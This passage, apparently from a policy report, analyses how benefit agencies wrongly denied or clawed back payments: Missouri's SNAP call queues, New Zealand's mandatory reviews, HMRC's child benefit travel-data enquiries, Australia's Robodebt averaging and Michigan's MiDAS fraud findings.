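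Federal guidance on these call centres mentions a standard staffing formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that a caller who hangs up never rings back. But people who need food and have nowhere else to get it will ring again, so abandoned calls add to later queues. An agency that relies on the formula will hire too few people. Callers who get through also ring again later, because they need another interview when they renew.

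Daw and colleagues built a model that includes these return calls. It tracks the people in the queue, those who will ring back within hours or days, and those who are enrolled and will later have to renew. Once a call centre is permanently overloaded, their equations reduce to a simple relation:

D = N + R − S

where D is the number of households that give up for good each day (the model's procedural denials), N is the number of new applicants, R is the number of enrolled households due to renew, and S is the number of interviews that staff complete successfully.

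If a hypothetical agency receives 500 applications and 800 renewals a day but staff complete only 1,200 interviews, 100 households a day are denied benefits or lose them for lack of an interview, whether or not they are eligible. If each caller became half as likely to give up for good, twice as many people would be on hold, and 100 households a day would still miss their interviews. Telling claimants to keep trying cannot help them as a group, because each caller who gets through takes another's place.

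Renewing less often helps. If the state doubled the time between renewals, and households left SNAP for other reasons at the same rate as before, renewals would settle at about 500 a day. They would not fall to 400, because more households would stay enrolled. Staff would then have 1,000 interviews to hold and time for 1,200, so the queue would clear without hiring anyone.

Missouri estimated that it needed more than 400 staff for interviews alone to answer 80% of calls within two minutes. It had between 200 and 300, who also handled other calls. Daw and colleagues argue that the state could reach the same performance with fewer new staff if it also changed the process, for example by shortening calls or spacing out renewals. Their model simplifies by treating callers as a steady flow, and they had to infer the number of repeat calls because the agency's data did not include them. But the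 main point does not depend on exact figures. An agency that completes fewer interviews than its own rules require will turn people away, however quickly it answers the callers who get through.

Letting applicants call for an interview can help or harm them, depending on whether there are enough staff to answer. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which applicants could call when it suited them, and approvals rose by 6%. Missouri also left it to applicants to call, but often nobody answered. Courts have more difficulty fixing this kind of failure than a wrongly coded rule. A judge can end an unlawful data match by ordering the agency to delete it, but an order to answer the phone leaves open how many people the agency must hire and what else it must change.

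### What happens when the agency is late

New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) also fell behind with its work in 2026, and in this case a default setting meant that people lost income because of the delay. A 2025 law requires people on certain benefits to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. MSD began these checks in March 2026 and expects to carry out about 330,000 a year.

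MSD's *Mandatory Reviews*, a table of the scheme's design, lists four possibilities. If the person confirms that nothing has changed, the payment continues automatically. If something has changed, a staff member deals with it. If the person says she cannot finish in time, a staff member can give her up to 20 more working days or exempt her. If she does not respond, the payment "automatically stops at review date". The table has no entry for someone who returns the form on time but is still waiting for a staff member to deal with it on that date.

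According to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), the backlog led to suspensions for 2,460 people on a main benefit, with average arrears of NZ$390, and for 11,990 people receiving supplementary payments such as help with rent, with average arrears of NZ$140. Some had their payments restored before the next one was due and lost nothing. Separately, pensioners missed winter energy payments because the ministry had left a clause out of the legislation. The count of people affected by that mistake has since risen to 16,270.

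The ministry had expected about a third of those who replied to report a change. Around 80% did, so nearly two and a half times as many replies as planned needed a staff member. Fewer people than expected used the online form, and a fault stopped some email alerts from going out. The high share of changes suggests that many of the ministry's records were out of date, which supports the case for the reviews. But the more outdated records the reviews found, the longer the backlog grew and the more people lost money they were owed.

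There had been warnings. MSD's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) argued for automation on the grounds that the ministry had too few staff to do the reviews by hand. A quality panel replied that the case would have been stronger with data on how many staff manual reviews would need. Then, in May 2025, a member of the public asked in a freedom of information request whether the ministry checked if existing review forms had been returned before it sent suspension letters. MSD (2025) answered in June that it had no tracking system to confirm this, no official advice on how to avoid suspending people who had already returned their forms, and no way to tell how often this happened without opening individual files.

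When the suspensions became public in August 2026, the ministry still did not know how many people had been affected. 1News' *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Christopher Luxon stood by an earlier statement to Parliament that no such suspensions had occurred, saying it was correct at the time. Staff eventually had to review 51,000 files one by one to find the number.

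The ministry could have prevented most of this by letting payments continue once a form arrived and stopping or adjusting them only after a staff member had read it. Delays would then have cost the agency money, giving it a reason to hire enough people, whereas under the existing rule every late form reduced what it paid out that week. Britain's child benefit enquiries also left families without the benefit while they waited, because the tax authority suspended payments first and sent parents a 14-page letter.

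Some people who are no longer eligible would return a form just to keep the money coming, but they would be paid only until somebody read it, and the ministry could ask for the overpayment back. Paying the people wrongly suspended in 2026 on time would have cost the ministry no more in benefits, because it owed them the money and later paid it as arrears. The ministry would have needed a reliable record of which forms had arrived, and software that checked that record before stopping a payment.

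## Checking a second record before stopping a payment

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), already held a record that could have prevented thousands of wrongful suspensions in 2025. HMRC pays child benefit and runs Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax. When travel data suggested that a parent had moved abroad, an official could look up whether she was still on a British payroll. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC made that check before it contacted anyone. When it expanded the scheme in 2025, it suspended payments first. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, has published figures for both years, so we can estimate the check's effect.

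### Why HMRC used travel data, and why it misleads

About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, which in 2026 pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Claimants generally have to live in the UK. HMRC checks this when they claim, but may then have no contact with them until the child turns 16, so a family that moves to Spain without telling HMRC can keep collecting the benefit for years. HMRC estimated overpayments of all kinds at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending on the benefit, and claimants moving abroad were among the most common causes.

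HMRC could instead have asked every family to confirm its circumstances regularly, as New Zealand now does for some benefits. HMRC argued that data matching was less burdensome because it would affect fewer than 1% of recipients. This is a good argument, since renewals in Indiana drove out many of the people who most needed help, but it depends on what happens to families who are wrongly flagged.

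Airlines send passengers' details to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, before departure, so the records include people who intended to travel but never boarded. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman whose child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. HMRC stopped child benefit for both.

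Return journeys caused more trouble. Britain does not collect border control data when people leave, and the Home Office could not share its data on arrivals through the systems it used, so a missing return flight looked like emigration. Parents had no return flight to the UK if they flew to France and came home by ferry, or if they flew out of Belfast, landed back in Dublin and drove home across the land border. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that 744 of the 826 Northern Ireland families affected by the 2025 rollout (90%) were eligible.

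The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

### The 2024 pilot

HMRC gave the Home Office the names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC staff removed 79 from the list for simple reasons, such as the claimant having died or already being under investigation.

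Experienced compliance officers then searched PAYE for evidence that the claimant had worked in Britain during or after the supposed absence. They had to use judgement, because a company director can stay on a British payroll while living elsewhere, and a pensioner abroad may draw an occupational pension that also appears in PAYE. The search cleared 527 people, or 12% of the original matches, and HMRC kept paying them without writing to them.

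HMRC suspended the other 3,656 payments immediately and asked the claimants to prove that they lived in the UK. At first it invited them to telephone interviews, but dropped these when few people attended. It ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply. HMRC judged 61% of the claims it enquired into to be ineligible, compared with about 50% in its other child benefit enquiries, and took this as support for suspending payments before enquiring.

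That reasoning was weak even then, because the other 39% were 1,411 eligible families who lost their payments before anyone had asked them a question. The payroll check had reduced wrongful suspensions, but it could not help self-employed parents, who do not appear in PAYE, or parents without a job.

### What HMRC changed in 2025

HMRC planned to run the expanded scheme with experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead and judged the payroll check too complicated for them. It moved the check to the end of the enquiry without formally assessing the risk. The Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, says HMRC left out the check to "streamline the process". The check formally remained part of the enquiry, but an official who finds a parent's wages after her payments have stopped can only correct the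 mistake, not prevent it.

Claimants had to do more in the rollout than in the pilot. The pilot form had 14 questions, but in the rollout, anyone whose travel record showed a trip to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) got a 14-page letter with 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner. HMRC cannot say how many people received this letter, but believes most did. HMRC also asked for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor.

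The Home Office's matches also changed by accident to cover absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Parents had to account for old holidays, and some matches concerned a period before the child was born.

From August to October 2025, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them. Staff, not software, made each suspension, but without the payroll evidence that their colleagues had used in the pilot. By mid-October, the number of calls from parents had alerted HMRC to a problem. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, the highest weekly figure of the rollout.

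On 29 October HMRC decided to reinstate a simpler version of the payroll check and trained the new staff to carry it out. By mid-November they had checked everyone and restored 5,327 payments without needing to hear from the claimants. HMRC also let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and gave them four more weeks to reply.

### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

The National Audit Office put the results on a common basis by counting everyone whom HMRC investigated, including those cleared by the payroll check. These are the figures as of April 2026:

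| | 2024 pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible by other means | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible families whose payments HMRC suspended | 1,411 (34%) | 14,156 (59%) |

The timing of the payroll check does not explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both percentages include the people whom the check cleared. The timing does affect the last row. If HMRC had run its simpler check first, 5,327 eligible families would have kept their payments and the share wrongly suspended would have been 37%, close to the pilot's 34%. The delay in checking payrolls therefore accounts for most of the rise in wrongful suspensions.

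The fall in the share of ineligible claimants is harder to explain because several things changed at once. A five-year search probably picks up more families who went away and came back. Claimants also got the benefit of the doubt under the simpler payroll check. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people prove their eligibility by phone, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably made eligibility easier to prove.

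But that explanation could mean that some parents living abroad persuaded HMRC by phone that they were eligible. It could also mean that the pilot cut off families who were entitled to the money. HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply, so some of the pilot's 2,245 "ineligible" claimants may have been eligible but failed to answer the letter or find the documents. The published totals do not distinguish between these possibilities, so the pilot's rate is an uncertain guide to how many families had emigrated.

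The pilot's 61% is a share of the enquiries opened after the payroll check had removed people, while the 54% is a share of all the matches HMRC investigated. According to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), HMRC first told the committee that nearly three-quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found non-compliance.

Early results from the rollout made the scheme look much worse than it was. The Detail reported that HMRC had found only 1,019 claimants ineligible by the end of December, or 4.3% of the 23,794, but thousands of the 23,794 cases were still open. Eligible cases closed sooner because eligible parents have good reason to reply quickly, whereas HMRC has to wait for a deadline to pass before acting against someone who never replies. By then it had completed 93% of the eligible cases and only 10% of the ineligible ones. In Marks's figures,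 the ineligible share of closed cases rose from 8% in December to 41% in February, then slipped to 39% in July as some claimants won reviews.

HMRC had also miscounted. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) explains that the early totals included people whom HMRC had assessed but never opened an enquiry into. Correcting this reduced the widely reported figure of more than 17,000 eligible families at the end of December to 12,800. A summary by the National Audit Office states that "over 8000" eligible claimants had their payments suspended without warning, which seems to leave out the 5,327 who also lost their payments before the payroll check cleared them.

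### What the payroll check was worth

The rule was to keep a step if Δp × L > C. We can calculate Δp, the fall in the probability of wrongful deprivation, from HMRC's results. In the pilot it was 527 ÷ 4,183, or about 0.13. In the rollout it would have been 5,327 ÷ 23,794, or about 0.22, if HMRC had made the simpler check first.

The loss from each wrongful suspension, L, is less certain, partly because HMRC could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. Suppose a family with two children goes six weeks without its £44.95 a week. It later gets back the roughly £270 it missed, but meanwhile it may borrow or fall behind on bills, and a parent spends a morning finding documents. If we put the harm at £100, the check is worth making at any cost below £22, which would pay for more than half an hour of an official's time at £40 an hour. With the pilot's lower Δp, the limit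 would still cover almost 20 minutes.

The check also saves work later. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and handled over 22,500 calls about them, as well as sending letters and reading bank statements. Clearing people at the start would have avoided some of this work.

The check may also clear people who really have left. A family abroad with one child would collect about £1,400 in a year. Suppose a check costs £5 and each wrongful suspension does £100 of harm. Checking the rollout's 23,794 matches would cost about £119,000 and avoid about £533,000 of harm. This net benefit would disappear if roughly 290 of the 5,327 people cleared (one in eighteen) were living abroad and each collected for another year, so the check has to be fairly reliable.

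HMRC therefore had a reason to want experienced staff, whose judgement about pensions and directors helps to catch such cases. But it could have used a simpler check instead of none, with temporary staff clearing parents who had obvious, continuing British wages and passing doubtful cases on for an enquiry. HMRC adopted something similar in October, after the payments had stopped.

### Whether the questionnaire helped

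The long questionnaire was meant to help confirm claims from people who can live in an EU country and still receive British child benefit under the Brexit Withdrawal Agreement. HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information to confirm these claims. The extra questions might keep a parent covered by the agreement from wrongly losing benefit. But if a British family had only spent a week in Portugal, most of the questions could affect their claim only by making them more likely to give up.

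In an invented example, 12,000 families receive the long form, and each spends an extra hour on it. The agreement may cover 600 of them, and the extra questions save 150 of those from wrongly losing the benefit. Claimants therefore spend 80 extra hours for each loss prevented. Suppose 59% of the other 11,400 families are eligible, as in the rollout overall, and 2% of those eligible families abandon the form because of its length. About 135 eligible families then lose their benefit, which reduces the net gain to about 15 families, before counting anyone's time.

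Now suppose HMRC sends everyone a short form, and sends the long one only to the 600 families whose answers suggest that the agreement may cover them. The time falls to four hours per loss prevented, and the other families don't have to fill in the long form. The long form is a safeguard for the few people whose cases depend on their answers to it, but a burden for everyone else.

HMRC thus replaced a check that required nothing from parents with a form that took them hours. It was asking thousands of parents for bank statements and doctors' letters to prove that they lived in Britain while its own payroll system showed that they worked there. A manager who only counted steps might have thought the process had become stricter.

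### What the scheme saves

HMRC has a substantial financial case for the data match. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in incorrect payments (£17 million in the Treasury's answer). From those results, it forecast gross savings of £366 million over five years. Including some smaller compliance work, it expected to get back about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the Treasury and Cabinet Office usually want. HMRC valued the first rollout's savings at £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had originally assumed for the year, largely because it completed fewer enquiries than planned.

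These estimates count payments that would have continued without the enquiry. The £60 million is about £6,300 for each claim that HMRC judged ineligible, or more than four years of payments for one child. The true saving is smaller if parents abroad would soon have reported their move, if HMRC would have caught them some other way, or if any eligible people lost their benefit because they did not reply. But even if the estimate were several times too high, the match would still save more than it cost.

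The savings do not justify stopping payments before asking claimants, though, because asking first would have reduced the savings very little. An extra month of child benefit for one child costs about £117. Paying that to all 9,010 ineligible claimants would have cost about £1.1 million, less than 2% of the estimated savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it as an overpayment. That is about £120 for each of the 8,829 eligible families whom a payroll check would not have cleared. A month's notice therefore costs more per family than the payroll check, but it protects people whom PAYE misses.

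HMRC also suspended payments first to prompt people to get in touch, according to an internal report that The Detail obtained. This no doubt worked, but HMRC could have written to parents and suspended payments only if they ignored the letter.

### The 2026 redesign and its results

Under the process HMRC began in March 2026, staff check PAYE records before contacting anyone. If they find no evidence of continuing British employment, HMRC writes to the claimant and keeps paying her for at least a month while it waits for a reply. It suspends payments only if she does not answer, then gives her another month to send evidence before it decides whether to end the benefit.

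HMRC also improved the matching by adding ferry and Channel Tunnel records and by excluding Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland and children born after the supposed absence. The first form has 15 or 18 questions, depending on the destination, and many people need to answer only some of them. HMRC sends the long questionnaire only to people whose answers suggest the Withdrawal Agreement might cover them. It no longer asks for letters from schools and doctors, and since April claimants have been able to send evidence online.

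HMRC at first capped enquiries under the new process at 50 a week. By 27 July 2026, it had opened almost 4,100 and closed about 650. Marks reports that almost half of the claimants in the closed enquiries were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout, and cites this as evidence that the scheme still finds many ineligible claims.

The comparison makes the redesign look better than it is, because the count no longer includes people whom the payroll check clears. If we remove the 5,327 payroll cases from the first rollout, its ineligible share is also 49%. So the new figures do not yet show that the matching itself has become more accurate. They are also provisional, and the final ineligible share could well be higher, since eligible people tended to finish first in 2025. Claimants are still better off, because those with clear payroll evidence no longer get a letter and the rest have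 a month to answer before they lose anything.

By April 2026, HMRC had paid only £3,200 in compensation over the first rollout, to 51 people. It cited this and the low number of complaints as signs of how claimants had fared. The sum is poor evidence of how much harm the suspensions did, because parents had to ask for compensation and show financial loss or distress.

The Public Accounts Committee opened an inquiry into the scheme after the National Audit Office's investigation. Its *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026) notes that the Treasury Committee had called HMRC's approach "cavalier". Marks has accepted that HMRC made errors and promised to implement all of the auditors' recommendations.

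Overpayments have not yet fallen. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026) again puts child benefit fraud and error at £270 million, and the auditor qualified HMRC's accounts partly for that reason. Marks does not expect an effect before the 2027-28 accounts, and now expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, HMRC proposes to search for absences over a longer period, excluding any from before the family claimed the benefit. An older absence is weaker evidence of where a family lives now, so HMRC would probably flag more people wrongly and need the payroll check more.

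## Proof and notice before a debt is enforced

HMRC stopped money that families were about to receive. Australia and the US state of Michigan used similar data matches to demand back money that people had received, and often spent, years earlier. Michigan also fined people for fraud. Both governments used averages in place of evidence about the particular weeks in dispute, and treated people who did not reply as though they had no defence.

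### How Australia checked a discrepancy before Robodebt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients declare their earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, while employers report yearly wages to the tax office. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of figures for years before Robodebt. It reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

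The royal commission (a public inquiry with power to compel evidence) that later investigated Robodebt described these reviews in its overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces. A compliance officer first checked the file for anything that explained the gap. If nothing did, the officer contacted the person to try to reconcile the figures together. If they couldn't, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

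The first step took the least work and required nothing of the recipient. Cases with a simple explanation had dropped out before an officer wrote to an employer. The employer's records then showed when the person had earned the money, the one fact missing from the tax data.

### How the burden of proof moved

Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016. The department now treated the yearly tax figure as its main evidence of income, and could act on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. It wrote to people telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply or could not satisfy the department, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights, compared the result with the benefit paid and raised a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty.

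Replying could be just as risky. Some people logged on and correctly confirmed that the figure was their income for the year. Nobody had warned them that the software would then average it and charge them for the difference.

Parliament had not changed the burden of proof. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains that Centrelink had to be satisfied that it had overpaid a person in a given fortnight, which a yearly total cannot establish. The burden moved in practice because the department asserted the debt first and left the recipient to disprove it.

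Disproving a debt could mean finding payslips from five years earlier. At least when the scheme started, the department told people on its website to keep them for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or refused to help, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department could have used its legal powers to get the same records.

Robodebt did reduce red tape for employers. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), an internal minute of June 2014 suggested promoting the scheme as a way to relieve the regulatory burden on third parties. Employers would have to answer fewer requests for records because their former staff would look for the payslips instead.

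To charge the penalty, the department needed separate proof that the person had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. Officials seem to have assumed that any debt calculated from averaged income proved this too, so people with false debts were also falsely accused of breaking the law.

### How averaging created a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the financial year, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, earning nothing. Under a simplified version of the benefit rules, her payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

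| | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit, (income − 100) × 0.5 | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

With the 10% penalty, she owes A$6,435, although all the records are accurate, as they were in Joan Pickett's case.

Income averaging produced a debt for Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for six months, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. She told the royal commission it was "really obvious" that the department had averaged her income over the whole year, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

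The software could average over a shorter period if the employer had given one. If the woman's employer had reported that she left after 13 fortnights, the software would have assigned none of her wages to the months when she was on benefit, and she would have owed nothing. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Even exact dates would not have helped casual workers, because their pay can change every fortnight.

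Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. Someone who is on benefit all year and earns A$200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose A$50 of benefit over the two fortnights. Her average income is A$100 a fortnight, which is within the allowance, so she seems to have been entitled to the full benefit.

In 2014, before the government approved the scheme, the department compared averaged debts with amounts calculated manually and found that just over 95% differed. The figure counts debts that were too low as well as too high, and small differences as well as large ones, so it does not show that 95% of people owed nothing. But a method that is wrong this often cannot prove what someone owes. The department knew this when it could still easily have dropped the idea, and government lawyers had also warned that averaging might conflict with the law.

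Averaging was legitimate when other evidence showed that income had been steady. If a recipient confirmed that she had earned the same wage all year, dividing her annual income of A$26,000 by 26 would correctly put her income at A$1,000 a fortnight. Before Robodebt, officials averaged income relatively rarely, usually with the person's agreement and alongside other information. The Social Security Act also authorised averaging in certain circumstances, but the 2014 minute wrongly treated one of those provisions as a general permission.

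### Why so many people did not reply

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. Many of the others probably never saw the letter. The department wrote to former recipients at the postal addresses it had on file, or through online government accounts they no longer had reason to check. The officials who designed the letters left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would respond online.

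By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people who suspected a mistake could not see where it was. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The department also took money from current benefits and tax refunds.

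### Refunds and compensation

Two women took the department to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt from other evidence and reduced it to nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. The Solicitor-General then advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The department settled the second case, *Amato*, that November, and the court declared that averaged data alone could not establish the debt. The government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged tax data, and recipients began a class action the same day.

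In May 2020 the government promised to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, group members received about A$112 million in 2022.

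The group's lawyers had settled without evidence that later came out at the royal commission. Two group members challenged the settlement, and the government agreed to a second one, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) put the total at A$548.5 million, including up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. The government did not admit liability.

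SBS reported that about 125,000 registered claimants would share the compensation, an average of A$3,800 each before the company that funded the case took its commission. There were about a third as many registered claimants as people who received refunds. The two groups do not match exactly, but many people who could have registered probably did not, as expected from the low response to the original letters.

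The terms at least require less proof where the government's records are good evidence of harm. People who paid a debt based wholly on averaging can choose a fixed sum, for which the notice proposed A$750 to A$1,750. People who paid nothing must show that the debt caused them some loss. Larger awards require an individual assessment and can reach A$50,000 for a physical injury or psychiatric illness that a doctor has documented. Relatives can claim for their own psychiatric illness if a debt contributed to a family member's death. The first payments after individual assessment are not due until mid-2028.

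### The time limit on old debts

Australian law had effectively given the government six years to bring proceedings to recover benefit debts. Parliament repealed that limit through a budget savings act in 2016, while the government was demanding evidence from years earlier under Robodebt. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended restoring the limit and argued that benefit recipients should be on the same footing as other debtors. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, in full or in principle, according to Services Australia.

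A time limit on recovering debts is a friction that loses the state some money, because a few people who were overpaid will never have to repay the money. It is still a safeguard if old evidence is poor enough. After six years, the payslips have gone and the employer may have closed, so neither side can reliably establish what happened. The state can limit this loss because it already has the tax data and chooses when to compare them. The department used to match its records every year, which left plenty of time to recover a debt within six years.

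The limit would not have prevented Robodebt. The scheme initially went back about five years, so most of its early debts would probably have fallen within the limit. A limit also protects people less if it starts only when an official discovers the discrepancy, because an agency can then run a new data match on a decade-old record and still be within the limit.

The department advised people to keep payslips for six months, then asked for payslips up to five years old. Agencies should therefore tell people how long to keep their evidence, and should not demand it after that.

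### How Michigan's software inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The fullest account of how it worked is in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), where Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS used "logic trees", fixed sequences of rules that the agency had written.

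When the software found a discrepancy between an employer's wage records and a person's claim, it sent the person a questionnaire. People who had agreed to electronic correspondence had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived in time, the software recorded that the person had intentionally misled the agency.

Answering the questionnaire did not necessarily help. It was multiple-choice, and some options led straight to a finding of fraud, even if the person also indicated that she had not given false information on purpose. The software could not determine intent, so the agency was treating a missed deadline as proof both that it had overpaid someone and that the person had lied. A missed deadline is weak evidence of an overpayment and almost no evidence of a lie.

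Michigan averaged income too. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had advised the agency to spread earnings evenly if the employer did not respond and the claimant could not provide credible information. The agency decided that Khadija Cole had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks and that it had overpaid her by $362 in each. It charged her $4,706 plus a penalty of $18,824. The identical weekly amounts suggest averaging, though they could also come from a fixed salary. Cole later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency during her bankruptcy, so we can't conclude that she owed nothing.

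CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the consequences seemed too punitive. It suggested that the questionnaire offer fewer answers that pointed to an innocent mistake. But it also recommended warning people that the questionnaire concerned fraud and that they had to complete it, and having an examiner review the software's recommendations. The agency's new form left out the warnings and the facts behind the accusation, which the old form had included.

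The staff's hesitation was an informal safeguard, much like the help Indiana's caseworkers gave with forms. Officials who knew that a fraud finding could bring a penalty of several times the overpayment had a reason to double-check it, but the logic trees included nothing to replace that caution.

### Where the notices went

People who had chosen electronic correspondence got an email asking them to check their online account. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account in May 2014. She didn't answer, and a year later the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails and had stopped reading its letters online because she was no longer claiming benefits. She had agreed to check her account, so she bears some responsibility. But before imposing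 a penalty that large, the agency could easily have mailed her a letter explaining what was at stake.

Paper notices often went to old addresses. In late 2014 a questionnaire mailed to Michelle Davison came back as undeliverable. The next month, she called the agency about her online account and gave her new address, but the agency did not send the questionnaire again. Two weeks after her call, it found that she had committed fraud. Davison said she learned of the finding only when the government took her federal tax refund. She appealed late and won in 2017.

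After a finding of fraud, the software issued two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. The agency explained why it thought it had overpaid the person, but not why it thought she had acted deliberately. She had 30 days to appeal. The notices did not mention that she could appeal later if she had a good reason, which people with an old address on file most needed to know. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, plus interest. If she did not pay, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

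According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested online within the deadline, but this did not stop the agency from taking his tax refund the following June, before it had resolved the protest. In September, the agency decided that he had been eligible for his benefits all along, and it returned the money.

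### Error rates with and without staff

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases that people had not appealed. It reported the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
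|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The more familiar figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, when it had covered 22,427 cases decided by the computer (Associated Press, 2017). The final figure of 85% is a better estimate because it covers almost twice as many cases.

The agency stated that in most of the reversed cases it had overpaid people who had not intended to commit fraud. These people could still owe the overpayment, but the agency had been wrong to call them fraudsters and multiply the debt. Neither figure therefore measures the share of people who had been entitled to all their benefits.

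Staff involvement probably accounts for only part of the 41-percentage-point difference in error rates, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and the cases it referred may have had stronger evidence. Some staff involvement was also minimal. In Cole's cases, employees opened the files, and the software then moved them from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds. When staff did decide a case, they may have been applying the same logic trees. Even with staff involved, the error rate was 44%, which is far too high for decisions with such heavy penalties.

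The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. Federal officials had since disallowed this use of averaging, so the agency reversed the fraud finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which many did not. Some of these people may have been working while they claimed benefits, but the agency could not prove it, and under a proper burden of proof it should lose such cases.

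Another 15% of the reversals came from reaching the claimant and learning something new, and 7.5% came from information that arrived after the decision and that nobody had considered.

Even a modest effect would justify some checking. The agency expected to refund about $20.8 million, or roughly $470 for each reversed finding across both groups. If only a quarter of the 41-point gap was due to staff, then Δp was about 0.1 and a check was worth up to $47 a case, enough to pay for about an hour of a clerk's time. This estimate counts only the money the agency had taken, not the damage to people's credit, their lost access to new benefits or the distress of a fraud accusation.

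### What the courts decided about MiDAS

An early federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement that required Michigan to suspend collections and review its automated fraud findings. The state later banned findings of fraud based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

Cahoo and others sued officials and contractors for violating their right to due process, and the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit let that claim go ahead in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The plaintiffs alleged that the agency had ended people's eligibility and seized money without adequate notice or a chance to be heard, and the judges thought any reasonable official would have known that this was unlawful. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled that the agency's forms did not adequately tell people they were being accused of fraud.

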